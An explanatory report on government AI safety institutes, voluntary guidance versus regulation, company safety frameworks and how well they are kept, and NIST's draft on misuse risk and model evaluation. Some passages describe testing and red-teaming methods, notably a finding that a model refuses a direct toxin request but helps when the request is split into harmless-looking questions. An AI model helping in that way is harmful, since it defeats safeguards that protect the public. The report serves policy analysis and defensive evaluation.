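# Government AI safety guidance to industry, and its links to incentives and regulation

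## Who issues AI safety guidance and how it can gain force

A government AI safety body is a state organisation that tests advanced AI models, works on standards and advises industry on the models' risks, usually without any power to compel the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By February 2026, nine countries and the European Union had such bodies in an international network. Companies can legally ignore the advice, so its effect depends mostly on how they, their customers, judges and legislators respond to it.

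### The bodies and their mandates

The UK government acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In her foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called OpenAI's release of ChatGPT a year earlier a "Sputnik moment". The document gives two reasons for the government to test models itself. The companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. For example, to judge whether a chatbot gives real help with a nerve agent, a tester has to know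 which of its answers are right. The government also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release models.

Other governments copied much of this. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They found that each had three functions: research, work on standards, and cooperation between governments, industry and academia. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, were part of all three functions. In their view, the lack of regulatory powers benefited the institutes by keeping them small, quick and out of political fights.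 But they also thought government status gave the institutes some leverage, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks stricter enforcement later.

The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under either name). TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the change as a turn away from misinformation and the social effects of AI, although Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, said the work would stay the same. In 2026 the government moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. UK AISI tests models before their public release (pre-deployment testing) under voluntary agreements with developers, and its access to the models is not guaranteed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister,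 told reporters in October 2026 that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reformed it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) announced, and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI. The extra letter comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gives the new term the existing legal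 definition of AI (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*), so the renaming does not mark a new kind of system.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate. CAISSI writes guidelines and best practices on security, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and signs voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses foreign models and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. In addition, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task that the British founding paper does not include.

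Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. As of late 2024, the institute had ruled out doing its own research and development. It planned to use other institutes' tests while it studied evaluation methods and worked on guidelines for business. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, in 2024. Araujo and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the centre had become a body of the British type. But CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank brief from September 2024, reported that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, which means attacking one of the most capable models in a controlled way to find its faults.

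The EU AI Office is the exception. It enforces the AI Act, a binding law, and later took on the duties of a safety institute. CFG doubted that the combination would work, since an office that can penalise companies may struggle to win their trust. It also pointed out that more than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. Araujo and colleagues saw some merit in the arrangement because regulators who sit next to technical experts may write better rules.

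Governments agreed on an international network of these bodies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and NIST dates its founding to November of that year. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Members compare testing methods, and some have made closer bilateral arrangements. Under DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, signed in May 2026, the British and Australian institutes share research findings and information on what frontier models can do. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* of October 2026 goes further towards common rules, with a plan for security standards that each country could recognise.

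### Guidance, standards, codes, incentives and regulation

People often use the following terms loosely, but the differences affect what a company has to do. Guidance is a government document that recommends practices and carries no penalty of its own. A technical standard is a specification agreed by members of a standards organisation, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A code of practice is a set of measures that companies may sign or follow, sometimes with legal effect under a statute. Regulation is a binding rule that a public authority can enforce. An incentive is an arrangement that makes a practice worth adopting, and it can be attached to any of these documents.

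Here is one practice, testing a model for help with weapons, in each form. The wording is invented.

| Form | How the practice might read | What a company risks by ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | Developers should test new models for help with chemical and biological weapons before release. | Nothing under the document itself |
| Technical standard | The tester shall run the 200 questions in Annex B twice, with safeguards on and off, and report both scores. | It cannot claim to meet the standard |
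| Code of practice | Signatories will run a weapons test before each release and send the regulator a summary. | It breaks a public promise and may lose a legal benefit |
| Incentive | The ministry will buy AI services only from developers that have run a weapons test. | It loses the sale |
| Regulation | No developer may release a model above the size threshold without a weapons test. | A fine or an order to withdraw the model |

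Guidance leaves most of the detail open. "Test for help with weapons" could mean a week with a dozen specialists or an afternoon with a list of questions, and a company could truthfully claim to have followed it either way. A standard specifies the detail but takes longer to produce, because organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have to consult widely before they agree on anything. Araujo and colleagues therefore separate developing standards, where experts work out good practice and write it down, from setting them, where an organisation turns the text into actionable and often enforceable rules. In 2024 most of the institutes only developed standards. Britain left setting them to a separate body, the AI Standards Hub, under the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI.

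### From a test to a published document

Suppose specialists at a safety body find that a new model refuses a direct request for help with a toxin, but gives the same help when a user splits the request into ten harmless-looking questions. To turn this finding about one model into guidance, staff consider what any developer could do about the problem and draft a recommendation to test with split requests as well as direct ones. They then publish the draft for comment. Companies may object that the test is expensive or vague, and academics may object that it measures the wrong thing. Staff rewrite the text, publish it, and revise it when models or attacks change. An incident can start the same process. In autumn 2026, NIST listed a CAISI document on key practices for incident readiness and response during the training and evaluation of models.

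The network's work on automated evaluations, tests that a computer runs and scores, shows part of the sequence in practice. In December 2025, CAISI hosted members, companies and technical organisations in San Diego to compare practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the exchanges produced a preliminary consensus and that the network published a list of key practices and open questions in February 2026. CAISI had recently released its own draft on automated benchmark evaluations for public comment, and according to NIST the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, which suggests that a body that has already written a draft has a good chance of shaping what others agree to.

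Many findings never become general guidance. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is useful to someone deciding whether to use that model, but it does not necessarily lead to advice for developers in general. When a government body tests a model's knowledge of weapons, it also cannot publish the questions and answers without revealing the information it is trying to protect. Public guidance on these tests will probably describe the procedure and omit the content, which makes it harder for a company to judge whether its own test is sound.

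An institute can publish software as well as documents. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A developer that uses Inspect adopts some of the institute's choices about how to run a test, even without reading any guidance.

### Five ways a voluntary document gains force

Voluntary guidance can gain force when companies adopt it, buyers require it, or courts treat it as the standard of care. Legislators can also give it force by rewarding compliance, referring to it in a law, or copying it into one.

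Adoption by companies is the weakest of these. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, may write a recommended practice into their safety frameworks. These are published policies in which developers name the capabilities they consider dangerous and explain what they will do when a model reaches them. A company can change its framework whenever it likes, though dropping a practice is more awkward once it has promised it publicly. A buyer, such as a bank or a ministry, can make the practice binding by putting it into a purchase contract. A supplier that skips it is then in breach, even though the government guidance itself remains voluntary.

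Courts can give guidance force after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the judge or jury decides whether the company was as careful as a reasonable company would have been, a level of caution called the standard of care. The injured party can argue, for example, that the company fell short because it did not run a test the government had publicly recommended, though the court need not agree. A company that followed the guidance can cite it in its defence, which is one reason for companies to want guidance to exist.

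Legislators can give guidance legal weight without making it compulsory. They may require companies to state whether they follow a named standard, or offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability or penalties if it followed a named framework. The European code of practice is also voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to prove compliance with the AI Act by more burdensome means. If legislators write the recommended practice into law, every company in scope has to follow it and an authority can punish those that do not. The practice is then harder to update, because amending a statute may take years, while a safety body can revise guidance when a new attack appears.

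### When following guidance pays

A simple condition ties these routes together. It is an illustration of the incentives, not a model that anyone has fitted to data. A company follows guidance when

$$C < R + F + D$$

- $C$ is the cost of following: staff, computing time, outside experts and any delay to the release.
- $R$ is the extra revenue that following brings in, net of the cost of serving the new customers.
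- $F$ is the expected fines avoided: the fall in the probability of a fine, times its size.
- $D$ is the expected damages avoided: the fall in the probability of losing a lawsuit, times the likely award.

A hypothetical weapons test costs \$3 million. It would bring in \$1 million from customers who like careful suppliers and lower the chance of losing a \$200 million lawsuit from 2% to 1.5%, which is worth another \$1 million. No law requires the test, so $F$ is zero. The benefits total \$2 million, so the company skips the test. If one large customer, worth another \$1.5 million, insists on the test, the benefits rise to \$3.5 million and the company runs it. A law with a \$20 million fine and a 10% chance of detection would also be enough, because it would add \$2 million to $F$.

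Buyers therefore affect $R$, courts affect $D$, and legislators affect $F$ and, through a safe harbour, can also affect $D$. A law that binds every developer also lowers $C$, because a delay hurts less when rivals have to wait too. Without outside pressure, companies are likely to adopt a practice only if it is cheap or they would have done it anyway.

The condition leaves out two other motives for cooperating. Companies may want to head off a stricter law, which is the leverage Araujo and colleagues had in mind, and some managers think testing is right. The more serious omission is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages beyond its assets add nothing to $D$. The incentive from lawsuits is therefore weakest for the kind of catastrophe that weapons tests are meant to prevent, which is probably the best argument for writing at least those tests into law.

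### Early criticism

Critics on opposite sides accused the first institutes of over-specialisation. Araujo and colleagues report that Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that companies can game safety tests, that such tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Other critics, especially American interest groups, thought that any focus on safety would hold back innovation and competitiveness. Araujo and colleagues suggested that the institutes publish their priorities and explain the order. The mandates have since narrowed, which gives the Ada Lovelace objection more force. The British founding paper listed bias, discrimination and psychological harm among the things to test for, while CAISI's mandate names cybersecurity,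 biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Another complaint was that a new body might duplicate the work of ISO and similar organisations, which already write standards, or blur who is responsible for it. The institutes can answer that they bring money and specialist staff to a slow process, which is a sound answer as long as they feed drafts into the standards organisations and do not issue rival texts. Araujo and colleagues also worried that the institutes would repeat each other's general tests, and suggested that they specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for instance, could focus on governing computing hardware because of their place in the chip industry. The paper also noted that only high-income countries had founded institutes, though this is less true now that Kenya is in the network.

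The hardest criticism to answer is that the institutes are too close to industry. They need companies to give them unreleased models, so critics worry about regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they are supposed to check. Friendly voluntary arrangements may also weaken support for binding rules. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, called the problem particularly tricky because the institutes would have nothing to test without good relations with companies. Araujo and colleagues recommended transparency, and leaving regulation to other agencies so that the institutes could stay technical. That division keeps testers out of decisions about fines, but they still have a reason to be lenient if a company can withhold its next model.

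## Published safety frameworks, from British guidance to company practice

The idea of a published safety framework came from outside government. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed it in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own by the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

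A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, had a threshold called CBRN-3 for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company tested its models against the threshold. If a model reached it, the company had to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and hold the model back until they were ready. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development.

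### The British request

Companies' earlier commitments to governments were looser. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, none of which required them to decide in advance when they would stop developing or deploying a model. They promised to attack their own models to find faults, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

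In October 2023, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, and it issued a paper to help readers judge those policies. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (UK government, 2023) lists nine processes. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is another name for a safety framework. Six others cover topics from the White House commitments, and the remaining two deal with monitoring misuse and controlling training data.

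The paper breaks that process into seven practices. A company assesses the risks of a model before building or releasing it, sets thresholds for the risk it will accept, and commits in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold. It adapts those safeguards to the stage of release, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It also tells governments and other developers how it assesses risk, and submits to internal checks and outside verification.

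Some of the advice is detailed. Thresholds should be based on observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Because tests can miss things, a company should also set a lower warning threshold. It should inform the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release. Outside testers should get enough time and a version of the model without safeguards, so they can see what a user who broke through the safeguards might extract.

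The government called these practices a "potential menu" and wrote that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination, so a company could pick two or three easy ones and still be in line with the guidance. The pressure on companies came from the request to publish their safety policies, because a developer that published nothing would have stood out at a summit about safety. It is also hard to say whether the government was guiding the companies or following them, since the paper drew on practices that some companies already used and others that academics had proposed, and Anthropic had already published its policy. Britain contributed by gathering the practices in one place and asking every frontier developer to respond to them.

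### Who published after Seoul

Seven months after that request, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They made this promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which mostly follows the British paper. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they chose them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Their approaches could "evolve", provided that they gave their reasons in public.

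Four more companies joined later, for a total of twenty. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven frameworks in early 2025, one of them a draft. METR (2025) counted twelve by March, and the list still had twelve in December.

| Status of the framework | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Published before the Seoul promise | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published between the promise and early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
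| Draft in early 2025, full version by December | xAI |
| Published by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Of the sixteen original signatories, ten had published safety frameworks by December 2025, three of them before promising to. The deadline seems to have mattered for the others. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford described a flurry of documents around the French summit, with new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. These five companies are unlikely to have finished at the same time by chance. After the summit the pressure was gone, and only Nvidia joined the list in the rest of the year.

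More companies published something than kept the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept it in full, though this is a demanding test because missing one component is enough to fail. Mistral and Zhipu fell short more clearly. In July 2026, almost a year and a half after the deadline, independent reviewers were still telling Mistral to publish a full framework, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none.

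### How well companies kept their promises

The most careful check of the earlier White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

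The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, as expected, since doing so also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly.

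Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower figure can be right. With three one-point indicators, the sixteen companies could have earned 48 points in total. Only five scored above zero and none got all three points, so together they earned at most ten points, or 20.8%.

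These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too high, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling audio and images. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The White House had set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments include criteria for fulfilling them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

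A simple check on the frameworks is whether they contain what the Seoul text asked for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for releasing models, some form of accountability, and how the company would update the policy. Only nine had capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI gave conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and Cohere gave neither, although all four had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control.

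In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the same twelve companies' documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect the youth of the field, and a company can behave well even if its document scores badly. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best commitment its competitors had already made on each criterion.

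The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision and who can overrule it. The best practices there scored 75% when combined, against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a chief risk officer.

Their findings also show how little of the more precise British advice the companies were following two years later. The government had asked for thresholds that different observers would interpret in the same way. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. For big decisions such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider". Readers of such a policy cannot predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether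 it kept its word.

The newest grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework but received a D-, mostly because Chinese regulation covers some of the same ground. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller documents as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, but they still found too few numerical thresholds and independent audits.

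The index's grades are subjective judgements by experts who worry about AI, and companies score higher on one of its 37 indicators if they endorse a public statement on superintelligence. But Stelling and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Anthropic leads in both gradings, though even its framework leaves the company a lot of discretion.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

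Anthropic then used some of that discretion in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

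The company's reason, as Semafor's headline indicates, was that it did not want to slow down while others went ahead. This is a serious argument. Suppose Anthropic and a rival both have models that could help with a biological weapon. If Anthropic pauses alone, a terrorist can use the rival's model, so the danger to the public hardly falls. Anthropic also loses customers and revenue, and perhaps its influence over how the industry handles the risk. But if Anthropic is a year ahead, a pause keeps the only dangerous model off the market, and the company loses part of its lead.

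The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were not persuaded, and called the retreat a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own, and some of those companies had cited competitors too. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that, under this kind of clause, companies that measure their risk against each other can all lower their standards together without any of them breaking its policy.

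The critics have the stronger case about the purpose of the pledge. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, so a promise to pause matters most when the race is close, and the new policy exempts that situation. The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, although it lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic's policy was still the best of the nine graded in July, so it kept some of its value, but it lost the commitment that would have been hardest for the company to keep.

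By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and all three said that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify.

### Why each company deviates

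A small example shows why no company wants to be the first to follow a costly safety practice, such as delaying a release until the safeguards are ready. Two companies each decide whether to follow the practice. The numbers are invented and represent each company's profit.

| | Company B follows | Company B deviates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company A follows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
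| **Company A deviates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B follows, A gets 3 by following and 4 by deviating, because deviating gets it to market first. If B deviates, A gets 1 by following and 2 by deviating. So A gets one more by deviating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore deviate and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have got if both had followed. This can happen even if neither is reckless or dishonest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

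Now let a regulator impose a penalty $p$ on any company that deviates, and suppose that it always finds out. Deviating then brings $4 - p$ if the other company follows and $2 - p$ if it does not. Following is the better choice in both cases when

$$3 > 4 - p \quad \text{and} \quad 1 > 2 - p,$$

which in both cases means $p > 1$. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, a company that deviates alone gets 2.5 where it could have had 3. Both companies follow, nobody pays the penalty, and each earns more than it did without the rule. This is why a company may sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to act alone. If the regulator catches only one deviation in four, the penalty has to be above 4 to have the same effect on a company that cares only about its average profit.

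Companies also interact more than once, and repeated interaction can replace the penalty. Suppose both follow the guidance until one deviates, after which both deviate forever. Let $d$ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. Following forever is worth $3/(1-d)$. Deviating now brings 4 in this round and 2 in every later round, which is worth $4 + 2d/(1-d)$. Following is at least as good when $d \geq 1/2$, so fairly patient companies could keep a voluntary promise without any law.

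That only works if each company can see what the other is doing, and outsiders often cannot tell even after reading every published framework. Each company must also care enough about later rounds. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole race will put little value on them, and its $d$ may well be below one half.

The example exaggerates in predicting that nobody complies. Wang and colleagues found that companies met about half of their commitments. Many of those commitments cost little or help sales, so meeting them posed no dilemma. The example describes expensive practices, of which a pause is probably the most expensive.

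### What aviation and nuclear power had

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied accident statistics, regulatory documents and expert assessments from aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both. They think consortia could also improve safety in AI, where companies have set up the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute has organised its own consortium.

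American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams visit member plants, grade them and press the weaker ones to improve. The members had a strong motive for checking on each other, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also had little to gain from being the first to skimp on safety, because most were regional monopolies at the time and could not take each other's customers. In the example, the payoff of 4 for deviating alone would hardly have existed. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant.

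Airlines are the better comparison because they compete for customers. According to The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025), aviation became safe partly because the industry ruled out competing on safety, and because companies, unions and government shared data about what went wrong. Since 1976, for example, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for someone who reports an unintentional violation. The waiver is an incentive to report only because the regulator could otherwise fine the pilot or suspend their licence, so even this voluntary scheme depends on a law.

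So neither industry disproves the example. Nuclear power had weaker temptations and a shared fear of the next accident, aviation had a common record of failures, and both were backed by a regulator with real powers. AI developers compete hard and have no comparable record of failures. Most have no independent officer or auditor who can challenge a decision to release a model. In the United States, no agency licenses frontier models as other agencies license reactors and aircraft. Some of this is changing, since California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework and the European code of practice requires signatories to have one.

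A consortium also can't solve every AI safety problem by copying the older industries. Aviation and nuclear power learned gradually from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to try again. Models also change much faster than reactors, so lessons from one system may not apply to those built a year later.

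The two success stories may be unusual as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that such efforts are rare, partly because governments developed many of the most dangerous technologies themselves. The average voluntary scheme may not work as well as these two. When companies made the Seoul promise, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed it but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

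### The White House Accord of 2026

The latest American attempt is again voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to a 26 October summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

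Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not break into other computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

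This is a sensible list. The last three layers deal with governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between what companies promise and what the best of them have shown is possible. Of the six companies, xAI would probably have to change the most, because in July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

The Accord does much less about incentives. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. In the two-company example, an outside auditor makes it more likely that somebody notices a deviation, but the penalty is still zero. The auditor's reports could change that if they reached customers, insurers or a court, but the four layers do not require anyone to publish them, so they may never go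 beyond the company's board. The companies did agree to meet and establish common standards, which is also how the consortia in aviation and nuclear power began.

Little has happened since. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring. By 26 October, no signatory appears to have announced an auditor or a board committee under the Accord, though four weeks is a short time to appoint either. The signatories also allowed for a binding version, accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

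## The American draft guidelines on misuse risk and model evaluation

Under the White House Accord, each company promises to monitor its models and let outsiders check the results, but it decides for itself how to test. The US AI Safety Institute had started writing advice on testing two years earlier. Its first draft, on misuse, came out in July 2024. Under its later names, CAISI and CAISSI, the institute has concentrated on how to test a model and how much anyone can conclude from the score.

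### Seven objectives for managing misuse

The draft on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, not with accidents. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The second version, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has seven objectives and is mainly for companies that build general-purpose models with capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety.

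| Objective | An example of what NIST recommends |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, list who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to complete and where the model could help |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Decide which safeguards each expected capability would need, and what to do if they prove too weak |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Limit which employees can reach the model's weights |
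| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test for dangerous capabilities during and after training |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Look for signs of real misuse after release |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Share information with companies that host the model or build on it |

NIST divides each objective into practices, gives recommendations for each practice, and lists documents that would show what the company did. Practice 4.1, under the fourth objective, is to test the model's capabilities before release. A company might worry, for example, that its next model could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent. It can start with quick automated tests, since a model that does badly on them probably lacks the capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, it moves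 on to slower and more precise tests, which chemists help to design. The testers should try to get the model's best performance by adjusting their instructions, adding software tools or training it further, because an attacker might do the same. If they have two weeks and an attacker could have a year, they should allow for that when they interpret the score.

Practice 4.2 is to red-team the safeguards. The company recruits independent chemists, gives them a clear goal and rewards success. It cannot ask them to make a nerve agent, so it chooses a harmless substitute that is at least as easy to make. If the team fails to make the substitute, an attacker with similar skills and resources would probably fail to make the nerve agent. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could, and the company should consider waiving any terms of service that forbid the attack.

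The company then documents both practices. For the tests, it lists the tasks and results, includes a sample of the test data, describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explains how the tasks relate to the feared harm. For the red-teaming, it records who was on the team, their goals, how much time and access they had, and how far they got. It can choose to share sensitive details only with national security authorities. These records are probably the most useful part for an outsider, because they show how much work a company did before claiming to have red-teamed its model.

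The draft is much less specific about what a company should do with bad results. NIST advises companies to weigh the costs and benefits of safeguards and to consider their own tolerance for risk, but it does not define an unacceptable level of risk. One of its firmer recommendations is that companies develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and that they adjust or halt development if they learn that this risk has grown. The draft leaves companies to decide what counts as a sufficient reduction.

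### Marginal risk

NIST applies the guidelines to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous paragraph from a chemistry textbook adds almost no risk, because an attacker could have read the textbook. It may add a lot if it can also work out why the attacker's procedure keeps failing.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not NIST's own, shows what a company would have to estimate:

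$$\text{marginal risk} = n_1 p_1 h_1 - n_0 p_0 h_0$$

- $n$ is the number of attempts in a year.
- $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- $h$ is the harm from a success.
- The subscript 0 means with existing tools, and 1 means with the new model as well.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, so one succeeds on average. With the new model, they make 120 attempts with a 1.5% chance each, so 1.8 succeed on average. The marginal risk is the extra 0.8 successes a year multiplied by the harm each one does. Testing the model's knowledge helps to estimate $p_1$, but not the 20 extra attempts. NIST therefore tells companies to consider how many malicious people there are, what they want and what other obstacles they face, such as controls on materials.

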